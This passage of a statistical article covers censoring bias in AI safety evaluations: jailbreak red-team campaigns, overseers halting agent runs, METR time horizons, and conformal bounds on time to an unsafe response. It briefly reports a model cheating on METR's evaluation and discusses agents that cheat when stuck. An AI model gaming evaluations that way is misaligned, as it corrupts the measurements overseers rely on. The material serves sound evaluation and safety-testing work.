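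Whether a limit is independent of failure can depend on how time is measured. Suppose every request gets ten attempts, and refusals are short while partly compliant answers are long. When time is measured in tokens, requests that get only refusals reach their limit early, while those that get long answers stay in the risk set. If requests that get partly compliant answers are also closer to breaking, a Kaplan-Meier curve against tokens will overstate the share that break, even though the curve against attempts is correct.

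### Abandoning the hard requests

Suppose half of 1,000 requests break with probability 0.2 per attempt and half with probability 0.01. The testers can tell from the replies which requests are hard, and they abandon all of these after attempt 3. By then about 26% of the requests have broken, and the 741 unbroken ones consist of 485 hard requests and 256 easy ones. Kaplan-Meier gives the weight of the hard requests to the easy ones, so from attempt 4 onward it applies a hazard of 20% to everything:

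Ŝ(10) = 0.741 × 0.8⁷ = 0.1554

The estimated share broken by attempt 10 is therefore 84%. If the testers had continued with every request, survival would have been

S(10) = 0.5 × 0.8¹⁰ + 0.5 × 0.99¹⁰ = 0.506

and the true share is 49%.

| Method | Share broken by attempt 10 |
|---|---|
| Truth, with ten attempts on every unbroken request | 49% |
| Attack success rate, counting abandoned requests as unbroken | 46% |
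| Kaplan-Meier | 84% |
| Success rate with abandoned requests left out | 90% |

The plain attack success rate (ASR) is much closer to the truth than Kaplan-Meier here, because abandoned requests rarely break and the ASR counts them as never breaking. A larger sample wouldn't correct the Kaplan-Meier estimate, which would settle at 84%. The Kaplan-Meier curve is correct up to attempt 3, before anyone gave up, so a tester who doubts the later part can report only that part of the curve.

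Extending the budget on promising attacks causes the same bias. If a tester gives every request three attempts and continues to ten only when the replies look encouraging, the data will match this example, and the curve after attempt 3 will describe only the promising requests.

Some stopping rules depend only on recorded results. AISI has released a tool, optstop, that keeps an evaluation running where uncertainty is high and stops it where the estimates are precise or stable. Such rules save computing time and needn't bias a result, but simple averages can be biased. Suppose a tester runs each task five times, stops if all five results agree, and otherwise continues to 20 runs. If the agent's true success rate is 10% on every task, 59% of the tasks will stop after five failures, and the tasks' observed success rates will average 5.6%. Dividing all the successes by all the runs gives the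 correct 10%. If the tasks differ in difficulty, this pooled rate gives too much weight to tasks with mixed results, so the analyst needs a model that allows for the differences.

### Halting runs that look close to failure

The bias goes the other way when a person or program halts a run because it seems about to go wrong. Suppose that in each hour, 10% of the agent runs still going are heading for a rule violation, and an overseer halts half of these just in time. Of every 100 runs, five are halted and five of the remaining 95 violate a rule, so the recorded hourly hazard is 5.3%. Over ten hours, Kaplan-Meier gives a 42% chance of a violation, whereas the chance without the overseer would be 65%.

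The error grows as the overseer gets better at predicting violations. An overseer who halted every run before a violation would leave none in the data, and Kaplan-Meier would estimate the unsupervised agent's risk as zero. Halting risky runs therefore makes an agent look safer than it is. In a safety test, this is more dangerous than the error from abandoning hard requests, which makes a model look weaker than it is.

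### Crashes and results for completed runs only

Leaving out runs that crashed, as many evaluations do, can distort a success rate even when the crashes are random. Suppose that, without crashes, an agent would solve an exercise after exactly six hours in half of its runs and work without success until a 24-hour limit in the other half. Each run also has a 5% chance per hour of crashing because of a server fault. About 74% of the runs that would succeed finish without crashing, but only 29% of the runs that would fail do, because they last longer. The success rate among completed runs is therefore 72% instead of 50%. Kaplan-Meier, with each crashed run censored at the time of the crash, gives the correct 50%.

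AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that these two OpenAI models broke into a simulated company network "in every completed run". According to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in the 11 runs it finished, and an unrelated infrastructure fault cut its twelfth short.

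The missing run makes little difference to GPT-6 Astra's success rate, which would still be 11 out of 12, or 92%, if that run had failed. The small number of runs matters more, since the 95% lower bound on the true success rate is 76% with 11 successes in 11 runs and 66% with 11 in 12. GPT-6 Astra's median cost of $429 is also fairly robust, because one more value can move a median only part of the way to a neighbouring value. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt, but Thesis9 reports AISI's caution that it might have succeeded with more time or tokens, so at least some of those failures are better described as censored.

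Leaving out unfinished runs can distort results more when there are many of them. *DeployBench* (2026), which tests whether agents can get research software running, reports results separately for runs the agent ended itself and runs that reached a time or step limit. DeepSeek-V4-Pro succeeded in 20 of the 25 runs it ended itself (80%) and GPT-5.3-Codex in 19 of 31 (61%). Across all 51 runs of each model, however, GPT-5.3-Codex was slightly ahead, with 26 successes to DeepSeek-V4-Pro's 24.

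DeepSeek-V4-Pro succeeded in only two of the 17 runs that ran out of time. A fixed time limit would produce a gap in success rates between these runs and the rest even if the censoring were uninformative, because it stops the runs the agent has not finished. To decide whether the censoring is informative, an analyst needs to know how the limit was chosen, and can't learn that from the gap.

Cheating raises a similar question. In its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) found more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same harness, and the measured time horizon depended heavily on how METR detected and treated the cheating. Suppose an agent has four honest successes, three honest failures and three runs in which it cheated. Its success rate is 40% if cheating counts as failure, 70% if it counts as success and 57% if those runs are dropped. The 57% figure is accurate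 only if the agent, without cheating, would have succeeded as often on those runs as on the others. If it cheats mostly when it is stuck, 57% is too high.

Choosing tasks by their results can also change conclusions about the hazard within a task. Zhao's simple calculations assumed a constant hazard, so the shift between the curves for one and two successes should have been 1. The shift was 1.73 when a task's chance of entering the analysis equalled the agent's chance of solving it, and 1.14 when the chance of entering equalled the agent's chance of failing. Dropping tasks that all models or no models solved gave 1.69. Each of these choices would make a constant hazard look like a falling one.

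Zhao's main analysis also excluded runs with fatal errors, on the assumption that the errors were unrelated to the outcome. Putting these runs back partly tests that assumption. With them included, nine of the ten strongest agents in METR's second data release still showed signs of a rising hazard, and in the first release the number fell from five of five to four. Excluding the runs therefore explains little of the evidence for a rising hazard.

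### Human times from successful attempts only

METR's human task times come from successful attempts only. For the main set of software tasks in the study by Kwa and colleagues, the calculation used 286 successful attempts out of about 460 attempts. A person who gives up after three hours has a censored completion time of more than three hours, so leaving that person out makes the task seem shorter than it is.

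The effect can be large on long tasks. Suppose people's completion times for a task follow a log-normal distribution with a geometric mean of eight hours and a geometric standard deviation of two. If everyone has to stop after eight hours, half of them will succeed, and the geometric mean of the successful times will be about 4.6 hours. An agent that succeeds half the time on such tasks would have a measured horizon of about 4.6 hours instead of eight. A log-normal model that included the unsuccessful people as censored at eight hours would recover the correct mean in a large sample.

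Kwa and colleagues acknowledge this bias. They report that, for longer tasks, often fewer than half of the human attempts succeeded. They expect they underestimated the length of these tasks, which may have led them to underestimate the models' abilities and how quickly those abilities are improving. They left out the failures because many seemed to have causes that don't apply to AI models, such as boredom, interruptions or a lack of the right expertise. The payment scheme also gave people a reason to guess quickly, or to give up early and move on to a task where they expected to earn more.

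Some of that early quitting is probably unrelated to how close the person was to finishing, and an analyst could treat it as independent censoring. But people who are stuck have more reason to leave than people who are nearly done. Treating everyone who quit early as independently censored would lengthen the estimated times, though probably not by enough.

METR counts the same quitting as failure in its success curve for people. The human time horizon was only about 1.5 hours, although people were paid for up to eight hours per task, and Kwa and colleagues consider it artificially low. Quick guesses and early exits on short tasks would also flatten the curve, so they may explain part of the steeply falling hazard that Hamilton found for people.

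The tasks with measured times are not a random sample either. According to Nguyen and Fithian, METR typically collected about four human attempts per task and used an expert's estimate instead when, for example, too few attempts succeeded. An analysis restricted to measured times therefore tends to leave out tasks that people found hard. The evidence for rising hazards in METR's second data release disappeared when the analysis was restricted in this way, and this selection is one possible reason.

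### Why recorded times can't show the connection

In 1975 the statistician Anastasios Tsiatis proved that the recorded times and event indicators alone aren't enough to test for informative censoring. *On the assumption of independent right censoring* (2019) gives a general version of the result, which also covers events of several types.

On a clock of attempts, the argument takes only a few lines. Let a(t) be the share of the risk set that breaks at attempt t, and b(t) the share of the requests that hold at attempt t on which the tester then stops. Now imagine a different campaign in which the event time T* has hazard a(t), the stopping time C* has hazard b(t), and the two are independent. In the imagined campaign, the probability of recording a break at attempt t is

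P(T* = t, C* ≥ t) = (1 − a(1)) … (1 − a(t − 1)) × a(t) × (1 − b(1)) … (1 − b(t − 1))

This is also the probability in the real campaign, because a request must get through each earlier attempt without breaking or being stopped, and then break. The same reasoning applies to requests that are stopped unbroken. So whatever the real connection between stopping and breaking, a campaign with no such connection would produce the same records.

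In the abandonment example, the recorded hazard is 10.5%, 9.5% and 8.5% at the first three attempts and 20% at every later attempt. The testers stop work on 65% of the unbroken requests after attempt 3. Two explanations fit the recorded times perfectly. In one, the testers dropped the hard half, and 49% of requests would break by attempt 10. In the other, they dropped 65% of the unbroken requests at random, and the attack became more effective from attempt 4, for example because the attacker changed method. In that case, 84% of requests would break by attempt 10.

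Knowing the test's design sometimes makes it possible to detect selective stopping. If every attempt resends the same prompt in a new conversation, each request has a constant hazard, and the pooled hazard can't rise unless stopping is selective. A jump from 8.5% to 20% in such a campaign would be strong evidence that the testers had dropped the hard requests. This doesn't contradict Tsiatis, because the conclusion relies on the constant hazards as well as the recorded times. Without such a jump, selective stopping may go undetected even when the design is known.

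Kaplan and Meier wrote in 1958 that the assumption of independent censoring "deserves special scrutiny", as *Deep Copula-Based Survival Analysis for Dependent Censoring with Identifiability Guarantees* (2023) notes.

### Worst-case bounds

The most cautious remedy is to assume nothing about the stopped cases and calculate bounds on the share of requests broken by attempt t. The lower bound is the share if none of the requests stopped before t would have broken by then, and the upper bound is the share if all of them would have. The gap between the bounds is the share of requests stopped before t.

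The tester abandoned three of the ten requests from the first section early (R2 after two attempts, R5 and R6 after five), so the bounds at attempt 10 are 50% and 80%. At attempt 5 the bounds are much closer, at 30% and 40%, because the tester had abandoned only R2 before then. In the abandonment example, the bounds at attempt 10 are 46% and 95%.

These bounds describe only the requests that the testers tried and don't include chance error. If the ten requests are a random sample, combining the lower confidence limit for 5/10 with the upper limit for 8/10 gives a range from 19% to 97%. With so few requests, the interval would be wide even if we knew how the three abandoned ones would have turned out. In large campaigns, chance error shrinks but the gap between the bounds remains, so reducing the number of unexplained stops becomes more useful than adding requests.

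### Sensitivity analysis

Worst-case bounds include extreme possibilities that a tester may have good reason to reject. A sensitivity analysis instead varies the strength of the connection and shows how the answer changes. One simple method assumes that after being stopped, a request would have had r times the hazard of the requests still under attack. For the ten requests, those hazards are 2/8 at attempt 3, 1/4 at attempt 6 and 1/3 at attempt 9. R5 and R6 would each have held from attempt 6 to attempt 10 with probability

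(1 − r/4) × (1 − r/3)

R2 also misses attempt 3, so its probability has a second factor of 1 − r/4. The estimated survival is the sum of these three probabilities and the number of requests known to have held for all ten attempts (two), divided by ten.

| Hazard of stopped requests relative to the others, r | Estimated share broken by attempt 10 |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 0.5 | 59% |
| 1 (Kaplan-Meier) | 66% |
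| 2 | 76% |
| 3 | 80% |

A reader can then work out how strong the connection would have to be to change a conclusion. For example, the estimate stays above 60% as long as r is more than about 0.56.

The range of r has to be based on what is known about why testing stopped. In the abandonment example, a range from 0.5 to 2 gives estimates of 71% to 93%, which exclude the true figure of 49%. The true value of r there is 0.05, because the hard requests have a hazard of 0.01 and the easy ones 0.2. When testers give up on requests they think are hopeless, a sensitivity analysis should include values of r close to zero.

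Another way to vary the connection is to use a copula, a formula that combines the separate distributions of T and C into a joint distribution. The usual measure of the connection is Kendall's tau. For two randomly chosen requests, it is the probability that the one with the later stopping time also has the later event time, minus the probability that it has the earlier event time. Tau is negative if testers give up early on hard requests and positive if they halt runs that are about to fail.

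Once the analyst chooses a copula and a value of tau, the recorded data determine the survival curve. For the ten requests, the Clayton copula, a common choice, gives 59% broken by attempt 10 when tau is −1/3, 66% when it is zero and 75% when it is 1/3. Tau values of −1 and 1 give the worst-case bounds of 50% and 80%. The two kinds of sensitivity analysis agree closely here, and r is easier to explain to someone who has run a red-team campaign.

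Some methods try to estimate the dependence instead of varying it. *Deep Copula-Based Survival Analysis for Dependent Censoring with Identifiability Guarantees* proposes one, with a guarantee that the data identify the answer. Because of Tsiatis's result, any such guarantee has to come from restrictions on the form of the model. Such an estimate is useful as one scenario among several, but a good fit to the recorded times doesn't show that the restrictions are true.

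### Weighting the cases that continue

If the tester has recorded the reasons for stopping, weighting can remove the bias. The analyst first estimates g(s | x), the chance that testing on an unbroken request with recorded features x stops after attempt s. A request still under attack at attempt t then gets the weight

1 / [(1 − g(1 | x)) × (1 − g(2 | x)) × … × (1 − g(t − 1 | x))]

Inverse-probability-of-censoring weighting gives extra weight to requests still under attack, so that they also represent similar requests that were stopped. If one in ten similar requests is still under attack, each remaining request has a weight of 10 because it represents itself and nine that were stopped. The Kaplan-Meier calculation is otherwise unchanged, but uses total weights instead of the numbers of requests at risk and broken.

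Suppose the testers in the abandonment example had recorded which requests were hard and continued with a random tenth of them. After attempt 3, that leaves 256 easy requests with a weight of 1 and about 49 hard ones with a weight of 10. At attempt 4, about 51 easy requests and 0.5 hard ones break on average. The weighted hazard is (51 + 5)/741, or 7.6%, which is correct for the whole set. Continuing in the same way gives the true share of requests broken by attempt 10, 49%, whereas Kaplan-Meier without weights would give 76%.

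Continuing with a tenth of the hard requests takes only about 330 attempts, compared with 3,300 for all of them. However, only about three of the continued hard requests would break by attempt 10, and each break would move the estimate by one percentage point. The estimate is therefore less precise than if the campaign had continued with every request, but far better than one that is wrong by 35 points.

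Weighting fails if the testers stop attacking every hard request after attempt 3, because the chance of staying under attack is then zero and the weight would be 1/0. With no data on hard requests after that point, any estimate for later attempts needs a further assumption. One option is to assume that the hazard for hard requests would have stayed the same. These requests had about 15 breaks in 1,485 attempts, or 1% per attempt, and extending that rate to attempt 10 gives the right answer of 49%. The assumption is reasonable when each attempt repeats the same prompt in a new conversation, but much weaker when the attacker learns.

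Weighting also fails if nobody recorded the difficulty. The analyst would know only that testing continued on 41% of the unbroken requests after attempt 3 and would give them all the same weight, which gives 76% again. A partial record helps only as far as it explains why testers stopped. For example, if testers stop when a judge gives the latest reply a low score, the analyst needs those scores as well as the harm category.

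*On treating right-censoring events like treatments* (2025) points out that classical survival analysis usually makes one assumption about all censored cases, whatever event censored them. The paper argues for treating these events separately, according to the question the analyst wants to answer. In a red-team campaign, for example, server faults may be close to random, while a tester's decision to give up depends on the replies. An analyst can estimate the chance of stopping for each cause separately, then multiply the chances of avoiding each one to get the chance of avoiding them all. If budgets are drawn at random in advance, the tester already knows the chance of stopping at each attempt and doesn't need to estimate it.

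### What a test report should record

None of these remedies works well without information about why each case stopped. AISI states part of it for an earlier simulated network called The Last Ones. Each run had a limit of 100 million tokens, the plotted results were averages over ten runs, and the plot marks the cases where it shows only a model's best attempt. That last detail matters because a best attempt is selected for its outcome and isn't comparable with an average. A full record would include, for each request or run:

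- the limit planned in advance, and any later change to it
- the reason for stopping, such as reaching the limit, a crash, an overseer's halt or a decision to give up
- who or what made the decision, and whether the rule existed before the run began
- what the decision was based on, such as the judge's score for the latest reply
- whether the case was repeated or left out of the results, and how far it had got by then

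Even brief notes on why attempts stopped can narrow the range of possible results. Suppose the record for the ten requests showed that a server fault stopped R2, and that the tester gave up on R5 and R6 because they looked hopeless. It would then be reasonable to treat R2 as independently censored, with the same chance of being broken later as the eight requests that outlasted it, and to assume that R5 and R6 were no easier to break than the requests still under attack.

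If R5 and R6 would never have broken, four of those eight requests break by attempt 10. R2 then counts as half a break, and the total is 5.5 out of ten, or 55%. If R5 and R6 were as easy to break as the others, the Kaplan-Meier estimate of 66% applies. Two short notes about the reasons for stopping narrow the range from 50–80% to 55–66%, before allowing for chance error.

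## Setting budgets in advance to obtain guaranteed bounds

An AI evaluator can set a random limit for each prompt before drawing any responses. The evaluator then knows the exact probability of each limit, so the weights that correct for censoring are also exact, and there is no need to work out afterwards why testing stopped. Doctors can't do this because they don't decide when a patient moves away or withdraws from a study.

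In a 2026 paper at the statistics conference AISTATS, Davidov and colleagues use such a design to calculate a lower predictive bound for each prompt. With a stated probability, such as 90%, the first unsafe response will come at or after this bound. If a prompt were known to have a constant 0.1% chance of an unsafe response, the average wait would be 1,000 responses, but the bound would be 106 at 90%, 11 at 99% and 2 at 99.9%. A 90% bound is a modest guarantee, since one prompt in ten may produce an unsafe response sooner.

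### Predicting a quantile and checking it

In practice nobody knows each prompt's chance of an unsafe response, so the researchers train a model on one set of prompts to predict quantiles of the event time T from the prompt's text. If the predicted 10% quantile is accurate, the first unsafe response comes before it in about one case in ten. The quantile could therefore serve directly as a 90% bound, but the prediction may be wrong.

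Conformal prediction corrects such errors by checking the predictions on separate cases, called the calibration set. Candès, Lei and Ren extended it to censored data in *Conformalized Survival Analysis* (2023), and Davidov and colleagues adapt a later version to designed censoring. Their calibration works as follows:

1. For each calibration prompt, predict a fairly high quantile, such as the 20% quantile, and cap it at a maximum M. Call the result f.
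2. Toss a weighted coin. With probability π, draw responses until the first unsafe one, up to a limit of f. Otherwise draw none.
3. Give each prompt that was run a weight of 1/π.
4. Use the weighted results to estimate how often T falls below the predicted 1% quantile, the 2% quantile and so on.
5. Choose the highest quantile level at which the estimated miss rate, there and at all lower levels, is no more than 10%. For a new prompt, the bound is the model's prediction at that level, capped at M.

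A prompt run with probability 0.25 therefore counts four times, for itself and for three similar prompts that the tester skipped.

The limit is either f or zero because a partial run would waste responses. If the bound being checked is 189 responses, a run that stops after 75 safe responses doesn't show whether the bound holds. The same problem rules out the simplest design, an equal limit for every prompt. With an average budget of 75 responses per prompt, that design couldn't check any bound above 75, while the random design can check bounds of several hundred on fewer prompts.

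The coin toss comes before any response, so it can't depend on how close a prompt is to failing. Censoring is therefore independent by design. Every prompt also has some chance of being run, which avoids the undefined weights that arise when testers abandon every hard request.

### Choosing the probabilities

If m is the chance that T falls below a prompt's candidate bound, the prompt adds 1/π to the weighted count with probability mπ and nothing otherwise. Its average contribution is m, as it should be, and the variance is

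m/π − m²

A small π therefore makes the estimate noisy. Because each bound is a quantile at the same level, m should be roughly the same for every prompt, and the total noise then depends on the average weight. Davidov and colleagues choose the probabilities that minimise this average within a total budget of B responses:

minimise 1/π₁ + … + 1/π_n, subject to f₁π₁ + … + f_nπ_n ≤ B

When no probability reaches its maximum of 1, the solution takes one line of calculus. With λ as the price of a unit of budget, setting the slope for each prompt to zero gives −1/π² + λf = 0, so

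π = 1/√(λf)

A prompt that needs four times as many responses gets half the chance of being run.

In an invented example, 100 riskier prompts have a limit of f = 100 responses each, and 100 safer prompts have f = 400. Running them all to their limits could take 50,000 responses, but the budget is 15,000. The best probabilities of running a prompt are 0.5 for the riskier prompts and 0.25 for the safer ones, which give weights of 2 and 4 and an average weight of 3. Running every prompt with the same probability, 0.3, gives an average weight of 3.33, as does spending the same expected number of responses on each prompt. The gain is larger when the limits differ more. With limits of 10 and 1,000 and an average budget of 50 responses per prompt, the best probabilities lower the average weight by 40% compared with equal ones.

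In the example, the tester runs about 50 riskier prompts and 25 safer ones. The table shows possible results at three quantile levels.

| Quantile level | Bound, riskier prompts | Bound, safer prompts | Riskier prompts that failed sooner | Safer prompts that failed sooner | Weighted miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 23 | 92 | 1 of 50 | 2 of 25 | 5% |
| 7% | 33 | 130 | 2 of 50 | 3 of 25 | 8% |
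| 10% | 47 | 189 | 2 of 50 | 5 of 25 | 12% |

At the 10% level, the weighted count is 2 × 2 + 5 × 4 = 24 out of 200 prompts, or 12%. This exceeds the permitted 10%, so the method moves down to the 7% level and gives bounds of 33 and 130. Without the weights, the miss rate at the 10% level would have been 7 out of 75, or 9.3%, and the tester would have accepted bounds that were too high.

### How strong the guarantee is

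In medical studies, analysts usually have to estimate the probability of censoring. The method that Davidov and colleagues adapted needs either those estimates or the predicted quantiles to be accurate. When the censoring probabilities are known, the guarantee holds however bad the predictions are. Bad predictions only make the bounds less useful, for example by giving a robust prompt a low bound. The guarantee also holds when a model's successive responses to a prompt depend on one another.

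The guarantee has a margin for chance. If n is the number of calibration prompts and γ the largest possible weight, then with probability at least 1 − δ the bounds hold for at least this share of new prompts:

90% − √((2γ² + 5)/n × log(1/δ))

With 200 prompts, a largest weight of 4 and δ = 0.05, the margin is 74 percentage points, so the theorem guarantees almost nothing. With 20,000 prompts the margin is about 7.5 points, and reducing it to one point would take about 1.1 million prompts. These margins are for the worst case, and actual coverage can be much closer to 90%, but "guaranteed 90%" is accurate only with a very large calibration set.

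The cap M ensures that no weight exceeds the larger of 1 and M divided by the average budget per prompt. But it also means that no prompt can have a bound above M, even if its true chance of an unsafe response is one in a million. With a larger budget, the tester can raise the cap without raising the maximum weight, and so make stronger statements about safe prompts.

### The RealToxicityPrompts experiment

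Davidov and colleagues tested the method on RealToxicityPrompts, a set of 99,442 sentences collected to measure toxic language. The first half of each sentence was the prompt, and Llama 3.2 1B, a small Meta model, completed it. The event was the first completion that Detoxify, an automated classifier, scored above 0.5 for toxicity. The experiment used about 30 million responses. The target was 90% coverage, meaning the bound should hold for 90% of new prompts.

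The comparison included two simpler methods. One used the predicted 10% quantile without calibration. The other, which the paper calls naive, drew each prompt's limit from a geometric distribution, independently of the prompt. Such limits rarely reach a high bound. With an average limit of 75, for example, the chance of a limit reaching 400 responses is about 0.5%, so a prompt whose limit did would have a weight of about 210.

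The uncalibrated bounds were lower than necessary, so they held for more than 90% of prompts. The naive method missed the 90% target at small budgets, and its results varied widely between runs. The optimised design stayed close to 90% at every budget tested and varied little between runs. Its bounds rose with the budget until they exceeded the uncalibrated ones. All five runs used the same division of the prompts, so the variation between them reflects the coin tosses and the model's random responses, but not which prompts were in the calibration set.

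An experiment with 100,000 artificial prompts, most of them risky, added two more baselines. Both ran each prompt to its predicted quantile or not at all, and gave each prompt the same expected budget where possible. Without a cap, coverage was near 90% at medium and large budgets but varied a lot. With a cap, it was near 90% at every budget, and the optimised probabilities reduced the variation further. Most of the benefit over the naive method therefore seems to come from the all-or-nothing limits and the cap. The uncalibrated predictor fell short of the target here but was too cautious on the real prompts, so a tester can't assume its errors will be on the safe side.

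The careful budgeting applies only to calibration. To train the predictor, the researchers drew 500 responses to each of about 49,700 prompts, or roughly 25 million of the 30 million responses. They are working on ways to make training more efficient too. After training and calibration, obtaining a bound for a new prompt takes one query to the predictor and no further sampling. The initial work could be worthwhile for a company that assesses many prompts, but probably not for a one-off test of a few hundred requests.

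### Changing the budget during a conversation

Davidov and colleagues fix each limit before the first response, so they can't use any information from the responses to set it. This is a serious restriction in a multi-turn attack, where the first few replies may show that a conversation is making no progress. *How Many Iterations to Jailbreak?* (Feldman and Romano, 2026) presents DAPRO, a method that reallocates the budget during the conversations.

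A tester can react to the replies without causing informative censoring if they record what each decision to continue or stop was based on and leave that decision partly to chance. After each turn, the tester can set a probability of continuing that depends on the conversation so far. A conversation with a 50% chance of continuing after turn 5 and another 50% chance after turn 10 has a 25% chance of reaching turn 11, so if it does, it counts four times. The probability of continuing must stay above zero so that some unpromising conversations remain to represent the ones that were stopped.

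Before the first turn, every prompt has about the same predicted chance m of failing before its bound, so only cost distinguishes them. After a few turns, the predictions differ. In the variance formula above, minimising the sum of m/π for a fixed expected cost makes each conversation's probability of continuing, π, proportional to √(m/c), where c is the cost of continuing to the bound. Suppose two conversations each need ten more turns and have predicted chances of failing of 36% and 4%. The first should have three times the second's probability of continuing, for example 0.75 against 0.25. Compared with 0.5 for both, this lowers the combined variance by about a quarter at the same expected cost.

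Such decisions need a forecast that changes as the conversation develops. *How Efficient Is Your Agent?* describes one for conversations of up to 200 turns. After each turn, a model uses the conversation so far to estimate the probability that the event will occur at each later turn. If the forecast is poor, the tester spends budget on the wrong conversations, but the weights remain correct because they depend on the probabilities the tester actually used.

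### Upper bounds as tasks arrive

*How Efficient Is Your Agent?* presents PROBE, a method for agents that receive one task after another. The event is success, so the useful bound is an upper bound on the number of steps the agent will need, which holds with a stated probability. In the paper's example, an organisation's employees use agents and want to know how many steps a task will take before starting it. If an employee stops a run early, the organisation can continue a copy in an isolated environment to check the bound. Continuing every stopped run would cost too much, so PROBE continues each one up to its bound with probability π and otherwise leaves it censored.

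PROBE adjusts the bounds after every task instead of calibrating them once. It builds on adaptive conformal inference, which keeps a running value for the permitted chance of exceeding the bound:

new value = old value + η(α − e)

Here α is the target miss rate, e is 1 if the task took longer than its bound and 0 otherwise, and η sets the size of each adjustment. A miss lowers the value and makes the next bounds longer, while a success within the bound makes them slightly shorter.

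When a tester checks only some tasks, the simplest correction is to replace e with 1/π for each observed miss, so a miss counts as 4 when π = 0.25. This is right on average, but a skipped task gets e = 0, the same as a task the agent finished in time. The bounds therefore shrink a little with every skipped task and jump when a miss is observed.

PROBE fills the gaps with ρ, a model's estimate of the chance that the task would exceed its bound, and subtracts a matching amount from the tasks that it checks. With π = 0.25 and ρ = 0.1, the values of e are 0.1 for a skipped task, −0.3 for a checked task that finished in time and 3.7 for a checked task that didn't. If the true chance of a miss is m, the average is

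0.75 × 0.1 + 0.25 × (−0.3) + 0.25 × m × 4 = m

The two terms with ρ cancel whatever its value, so a wrong estimate doesn't bias the adjustment. When the estimate equals the target miss rate, a skipped task leaves the bounds unchanged, which is sensible because skipping a task provides no information.

PROBE also chooses π for each task, using the same forecasts to estimate which choice would bring coverage closest to the target. Unused budget from earlier tasks can go toward longer runs later. The budget limit holds on average rather than in every case. The paper also describes a strict version that stops checking when the budget runs out, but it makes no claim about coverage after that point.

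### How PROBE performed

The paper's most detailed results come from records of agents working on GitHub issues. These results cover ten repetitions of 1,000 tasks, with an average budget of 15 steps per task. The table shows the share of tasks that stayed within their bounds and the average bound in steps.

| Method | Coverage, target 90% | Average bound | Coverage, target 80% | Average bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
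| Uncalibrated predictor | 82% | 80 | 70% | 63 |
| Weighted misses | 84% | 85 | 72% | 65 |
| Weighted misses, with a penalty for skipped tasks | 97% | 258 | 91% | 192 |
| PROBE | 89% | 113 | 80% | 80 |

PROBE came closest to both targets. This is a good result, because with bounds averaging 113 steps and a budget of 15, it can have checked only about one task in eight. But the paper mainly compares PROBE with the penalised method, which was certain to be too cautious because it adds a full miss for every skipped task. PROBE's bounds are less than half as long as that method's, but longer than those of the unpenalised version, which fell short of the target. PROBE's average bound at the 90% target also varied considerably between repetitions, with a standard deviation of about 20 steps.

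The outcome in these records is the number of entries in the agent's log, whether or not the agent fixed the issue, so it isn't really time to success. In a second experiment, on medical searches, the outcome is the number of relevant documents for each query, which stands in for the number of search steps. Only the third experiment measures time to an actual success. In it, an agent helps a model follow instructions and a program checks the answers. The first two experiments are fair tests of the statistics, but they don't show how well the method predicts when an agent will succeed.

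The difference matters because some tasks have no success time. If an agent can never solve 30% of its tasks, no finite upper bound can hold for more than 70% of them. An organisation in that position could ask for a bound on the time until the agent either succeeds or gives up, which is closer to the time measured in the software records. The experiments also assumed that employees had done no part of any run, so they didn't test continuing a run that someone had stopped.

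As with the lower bounds, the formal guarantee is looser than the results. If every task has at least a 10% chance of being checked, the guarantee after 1,000 tasks includes an allowance for chance of about 25 percentage points at 95% confidence, plus a term for calibration error. Reducing the allowance for chance to one point would take about 600,000 tasks.

### Particular prompts, new attackers and judge errors

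Both guarantees are averages over prompts. Suppose the bounds hold for 99% of ordinary prompts but only 9% of prompts about weapons. If one prompt in ten is about weapons, overall coverage is 90% and the guarantee is satisfied. Davidov and colleagues warn in particular against selecting prompts by their bounds. A company would be doing this if it waived safety checks for every prompt with a high bound, and the prompts it selected could include most of those whose bounds are too high.

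A tester could get a guarantee for each harm category by calibrating each one separately. Keeping the same margin would take far more data, because dividing 20,000 calibration prompts equally among ten categories would increase it from 7.5 points to about 24. Even finer categories would not give a guarantee for an individual prompt.

The lower bounds also assume that new prompts come from the same source as the calibration prompts. If the share of weapons prompts in the example rose from 10% to 50%, coverage would fall from 90% to 54%, even with the same model and bounds. A new attack method has a similar effect, because the event times in the calibration set depend on the method used. Bounds calibrated on repeated sampling of half-sentences give no guarantee for an expert who adapts to each reply.

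PROBE doesn't require the tasks to come from a fixed source, and its bounds can adjust when the tasks change, but only after misses have occurred. The guarantee is for the average over the whole sequence, so 90% coverage could mean 95% on the first 900 tasks and 45% on the next 100.

Finally, a lower bound applies to the first response the judge flags, which may not be the first unsafe one. Suppose a judge misses half of unsafe responses at random, raises no false alarms, and flags 0.1% of a prompt's responses. The 90% bound is still 106, but 0.2% of responses are unsafe, so the chance that the first unsafe response comes at response 106 or later is only 81%. False alarms make a lower bound more cautious than it needs to be. For PROBE's upper bounds, the dangerous error is a checker passing faulty work, because it then records successes too early and makes the bounds too short.
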